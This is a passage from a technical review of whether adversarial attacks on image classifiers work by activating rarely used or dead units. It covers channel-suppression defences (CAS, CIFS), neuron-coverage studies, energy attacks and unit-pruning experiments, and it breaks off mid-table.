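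In the network with ordinary training, the adversarial images activated the channels more evenly than the clean images did. They often activated channels that the clean images rarely activated, and they activated the usual channels less often. Bai and colleagues report the same pattern for the other classes and for one class of SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs.

After adversarial training, clean and adversarial images activated most channels about equally often. But when the channels were ranked by how often clean images activated them, adversarial images still activated some of those from about 350th to 500th more often than clean images did. Bai and colleagues regard these channels as redundant for recognising the class, and suggest that this extra activity partly explains why adversarial training does not work better.

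The threshold is low, so the counts include very weak activity. If the largest average is 2.0, a channel at 0.021 counts as active whether or not it affects the class scores. The threshold also changes with the largest average. If it is set separately for each image, and an attack halves the largest average to 1.0, a channel that stays at 0.015 goes from inactive to active. Bai and colleagues found similar patterns with thresholds of 0.5% and 5%, but they show these results only for adversarially trained networks.

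In the network with ordinary training, adversarial images also produced stronger activations on average than clean images. This is probably because PGD keeps raising the loss after the predicted label has changed, so the network ends up very confident in the wrong class. Adversarial training removed most of this difference.

### The class confound

These counts compare attacked images of one class with clean images of the same class. A channel that rarely activates on aeroplanes may activate often on ships, and an attack that makes the network classify an aeroplane as a ship will probably activate it.

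A simple model shows how much this could explain. Suppose each of the ten classes has 50 channels of its own, which are active on 90% of its images and 5% of all other images. Suppose also that an attacked aeroplane activates exactly the channels that a clean image of the wrong class would. If 40% of the attacked aeroplanes become ships and the rest are spread evenly over the other eight classes, the frequencies are:

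| Channels | Clean aeroplanes | Attacked aeroplanes |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane channels | 90% | 5% |
| Ship channels | 5% | 39% |
| Channels of each other class | 5% | 11% |

The attack suppresses the usual channels, activates the rare ones and makes activation frequencies more even, as Bai and colleagues found in their counts. But no channel in the model is rare across the clean data as a whole, and the model contains no unfamiliar pattern.

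The choice of layer makes this problem worse. In the penultimate layer, the score of class c is a weighted sum of the channel averages aₖ, plus a bias:

score of class c = Σ wₖ(c) · aₖ + b(c)

The wrong class t beats the true class y when

Σ [wₖ(t) − wₖ(y)] · aₖ + b(t) − b(y) > 0

For a correctly classified clean image, the left side is negative. A successful attack must therefore raise channels that favour t over y, lower channels that favour y over t, or both, whatever happens in earlier layers.

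A further test by Bai and colleagues reduces the confound. They attacked a ResNet-152 using 5,900 ImageNet photographs of dogs, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, and counted active channels across all the breeds together. A channel that is normal for beagles would not look rare in this test, because the clean images include beagles. The attacked images still activated the channels more evenly than the clean ones did. Bai and colleagues do not report how many of the attacked images the network still labelled as some kind of dog, and if it labelled many as something else, such as cats or cars, the confound remains.

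The counts therefore support the class-rare form of the hypothesis. They are also compatible with the dead-unit form, since a channel that rarely activates on aeroplanes could rarely activate on any class. They do not test the unfamiliar-pattern form, because each channel is counted separately.

### Channels that count against the true class

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison in *CIFS*, but sorted the 512 channels by the weight that connects each one to the score of the true class. A channel is evidence for the class if its weight is positive and against it if the weight is negative.

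In a ResNet-18 with ordinary training, clean images strongly activated the channels with high positive weights for the true class, while adversarial images tended to amplify those with negative weights. Adversarial training made the activations on clean and adversarial images much more similar. But the roughly 150 channels with the most negative weights were still much more active on adversarial images, and this lowered the true class's score.

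This ordering helps show what the rare channels represent, which their activation frequency alone does not. A channel that counts against "aeroplane" probably counts in favour of some other class, so the result fits the class-rare form better than the dead-unit form. This is not certain, because a channel could have negative weights for several classes and hardly ever activate.

Yan and colleagues also found that the adversarially trained network correctly classified 69.0% of cars under PGD but only 16.7% of cats. The most active channels for cars were generally those with the largest weights, while those for cats ranked only about 26th to 125th by weight. A class can therefore be easy to attack because its clean images mainly activate channels with only moderate weights for that class, even if no silent channels are involved.

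### Channel-wise activation suppressing

If rarely active channels make a network vulnerable, damping them should make it more robust. Bai and colleagues tried this with channel-wise activation suppressing (CAS). They attached a small classifier to a layer, which predicts the class from the channel averages and has one weight for each channel and class. The network then multiplies each channel by its weight for the class before passing it on:

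new output of channel k = old output × weight of channel k for the class

If a class has a weight of 1.2 for one channel and 0.1 for another, an output of 0.5 becomes 0.6 in the first and 0.05 in the second. During training, the network uses the weights for the true class. At test time the true class is not available, so the network uses the weights for the class that the small classifier predicts.

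This design suggests that the suppressed channels are not redundant for the network as a whole. If they were rarely active on every class, the network could damp them with one fixed set of multipliers, without first predicting the class. According to *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), a similar concern motivated a later method by Kim and colleagues, who argued that discarding non-robust features loses useful information and proposed adjusting them instead.

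The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at the end of training. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that also penalises differences between the predictions for the clean and attacked images. The margin attack raises the highest score among the wrong classes relative to the score of the true class. NAttack uses only the network's outputs, and AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks.

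| Test | Adversarial training | With CAS | TRADES | TRADES with CAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 84.3% | 86.8% | 83.5% | 85.8% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 46.5% | 48.9% | 52.8% | 56.0% |
| Margin attack | 49.0% | 53.3% | 50.9% | 67.2% |
| NAttack, 1,000 images | 45.1% | 83.3% | 49.3% | 79.4% |
| AutoAttack | 41.9% | 44.7% | 47.5% | 48.4% |

The largest gains, measured with NAttack, are the least informative because NAttack missed most of the adversarial examples. It left the TRADES network with CAS at 79.4% accuracy, but AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 48.4%, so adversarial examples existed for at least half of the images.

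Under AutoAttack, the gains at the end of training were 0.9 to 2.8 percentage points across three training methods. Networks often lose robustness late in adversarial training, so Bai and colleagues also tested the best version saved during each run. For those versions, the gains were only 0.1 to 1.4 points.

The multiplication itself seems to matter. When Bai and colleagues kept the extra classifier but left out the multiplication, accuracy under PGD was 44.2%, lower than with adversarial training alone. They also tested CAS against the attack from *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and Bailey, 2020), which is designed for cases where one part of the loss dominates the gradient and misleads the search. Accuracy under this attack was 46.3% with CAS and 43.4% with adversarial training alone.

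### CIFS and a stronger attack on CAS

Yan and colleagues object that the CAS paper did not show that the channels it suppressed were the intended ones. Their own method, channel-wise importance-based feature selection (CIFS), sets the multipliers from each channel's relevance. A small probe network makes a first prediction. CIFS then calculates how much the sum of the two highest class scores would change if each channel rose slightly, and converts this relevance g into a multiplier that is never negative. One version uses

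multiplier = 1 / (1 + exp(−10g))

A channel with a relevance of 0.5 keeps 99% of its output, while one with a relevance of −0.5 keeps less than 1%.

CIFS uses the two highest scores because the top prediction is often wrong. Under PGD, the true class had the highest score for 46.6% of images in the adversarially trained network and was among the top two for 71.7%. If CIFS used only the highest score, a wrong prediction would make it promote the wrong class's channels.

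The version of CIFS described above raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 46.6% to 49.9%. Another version, which concentrates activity in a few highly relevant channels, reached 51.2%. In that version, most other channels were nearly irrelevant to the prediction and usually inactive.

An attacker who fools the small classifier in CAS makes the network apply the wrong class's weights, which can damp the true class's channels. CIFS tries to avoid this weakness. Bai and colleagues attacked the final prediction and the CAS classifier together, but with a fixed balance. Yan and colleagues let the attacker choose the balance or attack a single suppression module. The table gives accuracy under PGD with 100 steps. Adversarial training alone scored 44.7%.

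| Target of the attack | CAS | CIFS |
|---|---|---|
| Final prediction only | 88.2% | 49.9% |
| Final prediction and both modules, with double weight on the modules | 50.6% | 48.8% |
| Both modules only | 46.6% | 48.8% |
| First module only | 43.2% | 52.8% |
| Second module only | 87.7% | 50.0% |

When the attack targeted only the final prediction, the CAS network was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones (86.7%). Attacking the first module reduced its accuracy below that of adversarial training alone. CAS was also less accurate than adversarial training alone under AutoAttack, tested on a sample of 2,000 images, where CAS scored 42.7%, adversarial training alone 44.0% and CIFS 46.2%.

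This conflicts with the small gains Bai and colleagues found under AutoAttack. The networks differed, though, since the main version of CAS had one module and the version Yan and colleagues attacked had two. CAS probably adds little or no robustness against an attacker who knows how it works.

CIFS did better at the end of training, mostly because it avoided the late loss of robustness. At each network's best point in training, accuracy under 100-step PGD was 49.8% with CIFS and 49.5% with adversarial training alone. On a larger network, CIFS was worse at its best point (52.0% compared with 54.2%). Combining CIFS with TRADES also reduced the smaller network's accuracy at the end of training, from 48.8% to 43.7%.

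Neither defence tests the hypothesis in isolation, because each changes how the whole network trains and depends on a first prediction that an attacker can influence. Still, if rarely active channels caused most of the remaining errors, suppressing them should have helped more, so the small gains are evidence against that idea for adversarially trained networks. They are weaker evidence about ordinary networks, where attacks shift channel activity much more.

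### Promotion and suppression of class-specific units

Other researchers start from what a unit normally detects instead of how often it is active. Kulkarni and Weng (2024), in *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, ranked units by their importance to each class. One of their rankings silences each unit in turn and measures how far the class score falls. They then ran PGD with 50 steps on five adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks and measured the average change in activation:

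| Units | Successful attacks | Failed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Important to the true class | −33.3% | −48.3% |
| Important to the class predicted after a successful attack | +32.6% | – |
| Important to other classes | +0.2% | −4.5% |
| Not important to any class | −0.2% | −11.7% |

In successful attacks, activity moved from the true class's units to the predicted class's units and hardly changed elsewhere. This is consistent with the class-rare form and is evidence against the dead-unit form, under which attacks should noticeably activate units outside every class's important group. This evidence is limited because an average can hide a few units that switch on, and a unit with little effect on clean class scores may still be active often.

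Failed attacks lowered the true class's units even more than successful ones did, but on average they did not raise the units of other classes, so lowering the true class's activity may not be enough for an attack to succeed. The comparison is inconclusive because the images on which attacks failed probably differed from the others to begin with.

Kulkarni and Weng also used their ranking of units as a defence. The network classifies an image, then classifies it again with only the 50 most important units for the predicted class left on in one layer. In the network they analysed in most detail, this left accuracy under their strongest combination of attacks unchanged at 56.1%. Adding slight random noise to the image in the first pass raised accuracy to 57.9%. Noise alone gave no gain, and neither did noise combined with leaving on 50 randomly chosen units. Keeping only a class's own units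 on therefore helped, but only when noise gave the first pass a chance of recovering the right class.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, separated the two effects at the level of pixels. They divided each altered image into small squares, removed the perturbation from one square at a time and measured two changes: the recovery of the true class's score, d₀, and the fall in the target class's score, dₜ. They then calculated

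promotion–suppression ratio = log₂(dₜ / d₀)

Xu and colleagues compare how much each square's perturbation promotes the target class with how much it suppresses the true class. They take the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of these two effects, and classify values above 1 as promotion, below −1 as suppression, and between them as balanced. For example, if removing a square's perturbation lowers the target's score by 4 and raises the true class's score by 1, the value is log₂(4/1) = 2, so that square mainly promotes the target.

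They also confined attacks to the parts of the image that the network relied on most for the true class. In one example, changing the network's label from flatworm to knot then required a maximum distortion of 1.2 per square, instead of 0.25. The original attack had relied on other parts of the image to promote the target class. This result agrees with the failed attacks in Kulkarni and Weng's study, where the other classes' units did not become more active.

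Xu and colleagues used a data set with labelled objects, materials and colours to find out what each unit in a ResNet-152 detects. When an attack made the network classify a table lamp as a couch, units that detect lamps activated less strongly and units that detect sofas activated more strongly. When an attack made it classify an airliner as a seashore, activation fell in aeroplane units and rose in beach units. The units that attacks changed most were more likely than randomly chosen units to match a recognisable concept, especially in deep layers.

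A unit that detects sofas on clean photographs is not dead, so this supports the class-rare form. But the method would probably miss dead units. It highlights the parts of an image where a unit's output is at or above its 95th percentile over the whole data set. If a unit's outputs come after a ReLU and are zero in more than 95% of places, that threshold is zero, and the method highlights the entire image both before and after the attack. The unit would appear unaffected even if the attack had switched it on.

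### Whether the most affected units are in ordinary use

*Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) measured how much each unit's output changes, on average, between a clean image and its adversarial version. In a late layer of a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, the paper compared the 20 most affected units with the 20 that contributed most to the wrong class's score. The two groups overlapped heavily for all ten target classes. Some overlap is expected, because a unit that an attack drives to a very high output will score highly on both measures.

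Zhang and colleagues' suppression test is more informative. They multiplied the outputs of the 10% of units most affected by attacks by a factor below 1. As the factor fell to about 0.85, accuracy improved on adversarial images but dropped sharply on clean ones. At about 0.7, both collapsed. If clean images had rarely activated these units, weakening them should have had little effect on clean accuracy. The network therefore relies on at least some of these units to classify clean images, contrary to the dead-unit form of the hypothesis.

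In late layers, the most affected units depended on the attack's target class, but in early layers they were largely the same for every target. A shift towards the target class's own units therefore cannot explain most of the early-layer changes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that early layers detect features that all classes share, such as edges and textures. A unit's output can change a lot on average whether or not the unit was rarely active on clean images, so we cannot use the early-layer result to decide between the forms.

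### The comparison with clean images of the predicted class

A better control would compare an attacked aeroplane that the network calls a ship with clean ships as well as clean aeroplanes. For each channel k, let pₖ(c) be the share of clean images of class c that activate it, and let q(c) be the share of attacked aeroplanes that the network assigns to class c. If attacks simply reproduce the normal activity of the wrong class, the channel should be active on about this share of attacked images:

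expected share = Σ q(c) · pₖ(c)

In the simple model above, this gives 39% for the ship channels. If the observed share were also 39%, the class confound would explain all of their extra activity. If it were 60%, 21 percentage points would remain unexplained. The dead-unit form predicts a large excess in channels that are rarely active for every class, while the unfamiliar-pattern form does not require an excess in any single channel.

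The clean images should also be ones the network classifies about as confidently as the adversarial images, since PGD tends to produce very confident errors. Neither Bai and colleagues nor Yan and colleagues report this comparison, although their per-class counts would provide much of the necessary data.

The closest substitutes for a direct test compare whole sets of activations. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* altered each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs ten times, targeting the ten classes to which the networks gave the lowest probabilities. One VGG-16 unit that responded to birds' heads in clean photographs also fired for altered images of other objects, most of which the network misclassified as birds, but did not fire for altered images of real birds. The unit's activity therefore largely followed the predicted class, which is an example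 of the class confound.

The shift towards the target class cut the altered images' average distance from that class's clean images to 73–80% of the normal distance between the two classes. To find out whether the altered images looked normal for their new class, the researchers fitted a Gaussian distribution to each class's clean training images and measured how unusual each altered image was under the distribution for its predicted class.

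A randomly chosen altered image was more unusual than a randomly chosen clean one 82% of the time in AlexNet, 85% in VGG-16 and 93% in ResNet-18, so attacks do not simply reproduce the target class's normal activations. In one example, the network classified a bulbul, a kind of bird, as a moving van, but a bird-detecting unit was still among the most influential. Bird and van units are both ordinary, but they rarely support the same prediction. This fits the unfamiliar-pattern form. However, attacks that target the least likely class may produce stranger mixtures than attacks for which any wrong label is enough.

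Granda, Tuytelaars and Oramas (2020), in *Can the state of relevant neurons in a deep neural networks serve*, found a similar shift in a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, using an attack that changes a small number of pixels. The altered images' activations were closer to the centre of the target class's clean images than those of other images from outside that class, but not as close as those of clean images in the class. The difference between the groups remained when the researchers used only the units most relevant to the class, but mostly disappeared with randomly chosen units.

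Granda and colleagues then trained a detector that takes as input the predicted class and the activations of that class's relevant units. When the network classifies an image as a ship, the detector must distinguish real ships from other objects that an attack has caused the network to classify as ships. Using less than 2% of the network's 3,272 units, the detector was correct for about 95% of images in a test with a one-step attack, 93% with the few-pixel attack and 88% with a stronger attack that minimises the Euclidean length of the change to the image, compared with 50% for guessing.

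Even within the predicted class's units, the altered images differed from clean ones. The detector used the strength of each activation, so the difference could be unusual combinations of active units or unusually strong or weak outputs. Granda and colleagues did not test an attacker trying to avoid detection. Neither their study nor the Gaussian test measured how often individual units were active, so the excess activity described above could still be zero for every unit.

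## Whether activating more units goes with misclassification

Counts of active channels show that attacks change which units fire, but not whether the extra activity causes the errors. If attacks work by activating silent units, networks should make more mistakes on inputs that activate more units. Two groups of researchers have varied the number of active units for other purposes. Software testers look for inputs that activate as much of a network as possible to expose faults. Others study inputs that waste energy by activating units that would normally stay off.

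### Measures of coverage

Software engineers measure how much of a program their tests run, because tests can't catch a fault in a line they never run. *DeepXplore* (2017) applied this idea to neural networks. Its measure, neuron coverage, is the share of units whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input. Researchers usually scale the outputs in each layer to between 0 and 1 before applying the threshold. The 10,000 MNIST test digits covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the units in three networks, so an attack could activate units that the digits did not.

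Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, added two measures of unusual outputs. They record each unit's lowest and highest output over the training set, then count the units that go outside this range on at least one test input:

strong neuron activation coverage = units above their highest training output ÷ all units

neuron boundary coverage = (units above their highest + units below their lowest training output) ÷ (2 × all units)

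Suppose a layer has three ReLU units. On the training set, unit A's output ranges from 0 to 5, unit B's ranges from 0 to 2, and unit C is dead.

| Test image | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean image 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Altered image | 6 | 0 | 0.2 |

At a threshold of zero, the clean images give 67% neuron coverage, and their strong activation coverage and boundary coverage are both zero. Adding the altered image raises neuron coverage to 100%, strong activation coverage to 67% (A and C) and boundary coverage to 33% (two of six possible crossings).

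Strong activation coverage counts any dead unit that switches on, like C, and any ordinary unit with unusually high output, like A. It is therefore an upper limit on the share of dead units that a set of inputs activates. Only units like C support the dead-unit form of the hypothesis.

### Coverage with adversarial images added

Ma and colleagues attacked 10,000 MNIST digits and 5,000 ImageNet photographs, then added the altered images to the clean ones, doubling each test set. The table gives strong activation coverage for three of their five networks. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a very small change that causes an error.

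| Test set | LeNet-5 (MNIST) | VGG-19 (ImageNet) | ResNet-50 (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 14.9% | 4.6% | 4.7% |
| With one-step attack | 16.4% | 10.5% | 7.0% |
| With repeated small steps | 20.2% | 9.8% | 13.1% |
| With few-pixel attack | 23.5% | – | – |
| With Carlini–Wagner attack | 14.9% | 4.7% | 5.4% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that higher coverage may indicate a better chance of finding faults. But they did not add an equal number of clean images for comparison, and extra clean images would also have raised coverage.

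On MNIST, the size of the test set could explain the whole increase. If the 60,000 training digits and 10,000 test digits come from the same source, a unit's highest output is equally likely to come from any of them, so the chance that it comes from a test digit is 10,000/70,000, or 14%. This is close to the measured 14.9%. With 20,000 clean test digits, the chance would be 25%, higher than any figure for LeNet-5 in the table.

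On ImageNet, a second clean sample of the same size should at most double the coverage, to about 9.4% for ResNet-50. The attack with repeated small steps reached 13.1%, so it pushed more units out of range than extra clean images would have. The Carlini–Wagner attack raised coverage by only 0.7 percentage points, so at most 0.7% of the units in ResNet-50 can be dead units that this attack activated and the clean test images did not. A few such units could still matter, but the attack did not need to activate many.

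Ma and colleagues also found that ordinary neuron coverage was almost the same for clean and adversarial images, at thresholds from 0 to 0.75. The result at a threshold of zero may be weaker evidence against the dead-unit form than it looks, because the counts seem to include many outputs from before the ReLU, where zero may not separate active units from inactive ones. Boundary coverage in ResNet-50 rose nearly as much as strong activation coverage (from 4.1% to 11.5% with repeated small steps), so many outputs must have fallen below their training minimum, which a ReLU that is off for some training image cannot do.

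### Perturbed images that keep their labels

A better comparison separates the effect of perturbing an image from that of misclassifying it. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) did this by perturbing 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images without changing the networks' predictions. The table gives strong activation coverage for these images, for clean test images, and for successful attacks on nearly all of the 50,000 training images.

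| Images | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | MobileNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 clean test images | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Carlini–Wagner, label changed | 2.7% | 7.1% | 1.6% |
| Carlini–Wagner, label kept | 2.3% | 4.3% | 1.7% |
| PGD, label changed | 23.2% | 15.2% | 10.4% |
| PGD, label kept | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In two of the networks, 1,000 images that kept their labels under the Carlini–Wagner attack pushed nearly as many units out of range as about 49,000 misclassified images did. Unusually strong activation is therefore not enough to change a label. With PGD, only the misclassified images pushed units out of range. That activity may have contributed to the errors, or it may have arisen because PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed. The perturbations that kept the label may also have been weaker.

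The figures for clean images are surprisingly low, because by the same reasoning as for MNIST, 10,000 new images should exceed the range of 50,000 training images in about a sixth of the units. The recorded ranges may have been too wide. If so, all the figures in the table are too low, but the comparison between rows still holds.

Random noise also pushed units out of range. In the same paper, 100,000 noisy copies of 100 test images, with each pixel changed by at most 0.1, gave a strong activation coverage of 1.6–2.6%. In *NCCR*, Pu, Song and Wang (2025) found that slight random noise changed unit outputs more in an ordinary CIFAR-10 network than in two adversarially trained ones. But the noise reduced the ordinary network's accuracy only from 95.0% to 93.5%, while PGD reduced it to zero.

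*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* criticises existing measures for giving high coverage to the perturbed images that kept their labels, which it considers weak tests because they expose no errors. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, disagree. They argue that coverage is different from the ability to reveal faults, since a test set of only unusual cases may find many faults and still leave most of a network's normal behaviour untested. They also argue that a perturbation can move an image closer to an error without causing one. To test this, they made 101 faulty versions of CIFAR-10 networks. The clean test set exposed 44 of them, and a perturbed version that kept its labels exposed 46.

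A difference of two is too small to show that the perturbed images are better tests. But the argument about distance matters for the hypothesis, because newly active units could bring an image closer to the wrong class even if its label stays the same.

### Coverage and robustness

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, compared 100 networks trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10. They measured each network's coverage on clean test images and estimated how large a change an attacker would need to fool it. Networks with higher neuron coverage tended to be slightly less robust, with rank correlations between −0.16 and −0.29. At −0.29, the network with higher coverage would be the less robust one in about 65% of randomly chosen pairs, ignoring ties.

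The dead-unit form suggests the opposite, since a network with lower clean coverage has more silent units for an attacker to exploit. The correlation is weak, though, and the networks had different designs, which could affect both coverage and robustness. Dong and colleagues also retrained networks on adversarial examples and found that the extra coverage from these examples was mostly unrelated to the gain in robustness. Yan, Tao and colleagues likewise found no consistent relationship between coverage and accuracy under attack (*Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, 2020). They also report that effective adversarial examples may not raise coverage.

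Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues came closer to an experiment on the number of active units in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They modified PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack to spread activity more evenly within a layer, so that previously inactive units would fire. They then generated over 200,000 images for eight networks, including two that steer a car. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between neuron coverage and attack success, while 33 showed a negative one.

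This is evidence against the idea that activating more units generally makes an attack stronger. It does not show that the extra activity protects the network, because the modified attack uses one perturbation for two goals and may be less able to cause errors for that reason alone. The modification pulls every unit towards the layer's average, so it does not target dead units specifically. Harel-Canada and colleagues also found that some classes normally activate more units than others, and that raising coverage pushed predictions towards those classes. An attack can therefore raise coverage just by changing the predicted class, which is another example of the class confound.

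*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) attributes coverage-guided tests' success at finding errors mainly to the search for adversarial inputs that accompanies them, rather than to coverage itself. It found adversarial examples throughout the space that the coverage measures divide up, not only in the parts that ordinary tests miss.

### Energy attacks

Some chips skip multiplications by zero, so a network runs faster and uses less energy when many of its units are silent. An attacker can exploit this with inputs that activate more units, and has a reason to keep the predicted label unchanged to avoid notice. In *Sparsity Turns Adversarial*, Krithivasan, Sen and Raghunathan (2020) tested such inputs on four image classifiers trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

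They measured activation sparsity, the share of activations that are zero for a given image. When they limited the Euclidean length of the change to the image to 0.8 or 0.9, sparsity fell by a factor of 1.16 to 1.52, averaging 1.25, with no loss of accuracy. If 60% of activations are zero on a clean image, a factor of 1.25 lowers that to 48%, so the active share rises from 40% to 52%. A change of length 0.9 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image alters each pixel value by only about 4/255. Without a limit on the change, sparsity fell by an average factor of 1.70, again with no loss of accuracy.

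The predicted label can stay the same because many of the newly active units have only small outputs. In one CIFAR-10 network, the perturbation raised negative pre-activations in the first layer, but the values stayed small. However, Krithivasan and colleagues found that setting all activations below a threshold to zero had almost no effect on the attack when the threshold preserved accuracy on clean images. The new activations were therefore not consistently weaker than those the network needs.

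The most useful comparison comes from the MNIST network. Perturbations found without regard to the label reduced sparsity by a factor of 1.85 and accuracy by 70%. Perturbations also chosen to preserve the label reduced sparsity by almost as much, a factor of 1.83, with no loss of accuracy. The network could therefore have nearly the same number of extra active units with or without errors. Both sets of perturbations must have exceeded the size limit, because sparsity never fell by more than a factor of 1.52 within it, so the images may have been visibly altered.

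A second comparison tested images made for one CIFAR-10 network on three others. Sparsity fell almost as much as when the researchers targeted those networks directly, but accuracy fell by nearly 60%. When the attacker could not see a network's internal workings, a further small change to the images restored the original labels and altered sparsity by no more than 2%. The errors therefore depended on details of the perturbation that hardly affected the number of active units.

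### Why activating silent units is not sufficient for an error

An image can activate many silent units and still keep its label, as many images in the energy attacks did. The attacks also suggest that an unfamiliar activation pattern is not enough to cause an error. The least sparse attacked images had 1.58 to 1.78 times lower sparsity than the least sparse clean images, so they activated more units than any clean image in the test set, and their overall patterns must have been new.

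These results are weaker evidence about dead units, because most units that are off for one input may respond to others, as in the sparse language models described earlier. An energy attack could activate thousands of ordinary units and few or no dead ones. A small group of dead units with large outgoing weights could still be dangerous, and a count of all active units would not reveal it.

The effect of newly active units also depends on which class they favour. In the layer that feeds the scores, a newly active unit favours the wrong class only if its weight for that class is larger than its weight for the true class. Suppose 100 units switch on with an output of 0.1 each, and the difference between the two weights is either +0.5 or −0.5 for each unit. Each unit then changes the gap between the two scores by 0.05. If all the units favour the wrong class, the total change is 5. If their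 directions are random, the changes mostly cancel out and the total is typically about 0.5. When the true class leads by 2, the label changes if all the units favour the wrong class but almost never changes if their directions are random, even though the same number of units switch on with the same outputs.

Newly active units can therefore contribute to an error even though activating them is not enough to cause one. In the same example, the label changes if the new units add 1.5 and changes in already active units add 1, but neither contribution would be enough alone. To detect this, a researcher would have to hold the new units at zero on the same adversarial image and check whether the correct label returns, because a count of active units doesn't measure their effect on the label.

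## Removing or silencing units as a test

Holding newly active units at zero shows whether they caused a particular error, but an attacker might still fool the network without them. To find out whether attacks depend on dead units, a researcher has to delete the units and attack the network again.

### The design of the test

For an ordinarily trained ReLU network, the experiment has four steps:

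1. Run a large set of clean images through the network and list the units that never activate.
2. Delete those units and check that accuracy on clean test images is unchanged.
3. Run PGD from the beginning on the pruned network.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on a copy that has lost the same number of randomly chosen units from the same layers.

Suppose the original network's accuracy is 94% on clean images and 0% under PGD. If deleting its dead units raises accuracy under PGD to 40%, those units were a major route for attacks. If accuracy under PGD stays at 0%, attackers do not need those units, even if PGD activates many of them in the original network.

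Other defences change how the whole network behaves, so a gain in robustness could have many causes. Deleting dead units, by contrast, does not change the output on the images in step 1. Deleting random units tests whether losing any units would have had the same effect. Random deletion will probably lower clean accuracy, because most of the units it removes are in use, so the network without dead units also needs to be compared with the original.

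After units are deleted, the network needs a fresh attack, because reusing adversarial images made for the original network exaggerates the benefit of the deletion. Suppose the wrong class leads by 0.3 on such an image, and a dead unit contributes 0.5 to that lead. Deleting the unit restores the correct label by a margin of 0.2, but a new PGD attack may be able to overcome that margin through other units. Almost any change to a network corrects its label for some images that lie just past the class boundary. The old images are sufficient for a one-step attack that starts at the clean image, because dead units pass no gradient there and the attack produces the same image before and after the deletion.

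Deleting stably inactive units, which are off on every image the attacker is allowed to use, cannot affect the result because the network's outputs on those images stay the same. Serra and colleagues use this fact to compress networks without changing their outputs on valid inputs. Finding that deletion has no effect is therefore informative only if PGD activates some of the deleted units in the original network, and researchers should report how many.

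The test applies only to the dead-unit form of the hypothesis, because the other two forms can involve units that the network needs.

### The closest published experiments

There may be no published experiment with exactly this design. Fine-pruning, a defence against backdoors, deletes units that stay dormant on clean images, but its purpose is to remove a planted trigger. The closest experiments on ordinary adversarial examples choose units by other criteria.

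In *DeepCloak*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2017) compared how units in the layer that feeds the class scores responded to clean and attacked images, then zeroed the units that changed most. They used a one-step attack and did not retrain the networks.

| Network | Units set to zero | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-10 | 1% of 256 | 94.3% → 93.7% | 29.6% → 39.2% |
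| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 10% of 512 | 93.6% → 93.4% | 23.6% → 26.3% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 10% of 640 | 95.4% → 94.6% | 25.5% → 29.7% |
| Small network, MNIST | 10% of 200 | 98.3% → 98.1% | 55.9% → 58.4% |

Two or three units in the ResNet therefore had a large effect on these errors. They were probably not dead, since removing about five units reduced clean accuracy by three percentage points. Gao and colleagues also describe testing all the adversarial images on each network, which suggests they reused one set. If so, the gains do not show how well the masked networks would resist a new attack.

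Suri and Evans (2020), in *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, ranked the units in the same layer by how far each one's output would have to move to change the label:

required change = (true class's score − other class's score) ÷ (unit's weight for the other class − its weight for the true class)

If the true class leads by 4, a unit's output has to rise by 8 to close the gap when the weights differ by 0.5, and by 80 when they differ by 0.05. Deleting the 20% of units with the smallest required change lowered clean accuracy by 9 percentage points and robustness by 3. Deleting nearly half the units, starting with those that needed the largest change, barely changed either.

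The second result is some evidence against the dead-unit form. In the adversarially trained networks, roughly the last 110 of the 512 units in this ranking had almost constant outputs over the whole data set, so the deletion probably removed many silent units. But it would have kept the most dangerous ones, because a dead unit with large outgoing weights needs only a small change. Suri and Evans also did not delete random units as a control, and they do not say whether they generated new attacks against the pruned networks.

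In their attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, targeting a single sensitive unit fooled the network on 34.1% of images at a budget of 8/255. Trying 16 units separately raised this to 99.9%, the same as PGD. An attacker who can no longer exploit one unit can usually exploit another, so it is important to run a new attack after removing a unit.

### Pruned weights and sparse activations

Researchers have more often removed individual weights than whole units. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (*Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, 2018) repeatedly deleted the smallest weights in MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and retrained what was left. Moderate pruning made the networks harder to fool, but heavy pruning reversed the gain, sometimes before accuracy on unaltered inputs fell. One MNIST network with 99% of its weights removed was 67.9% accurate under a one-step attack, compared with 78.9%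 for the full network.

They also trained MNIST networks with a penalty on the size of activations. The table gives the share of zeros among the units that feed the last layer, and the average Euclidean change to the input that DeepFool needed to fool the network.

| Network | Units at zero | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under one-step attack | Change needed by DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, no penalty | 45.3% | 98.2% | 28.6% | 1.32 |
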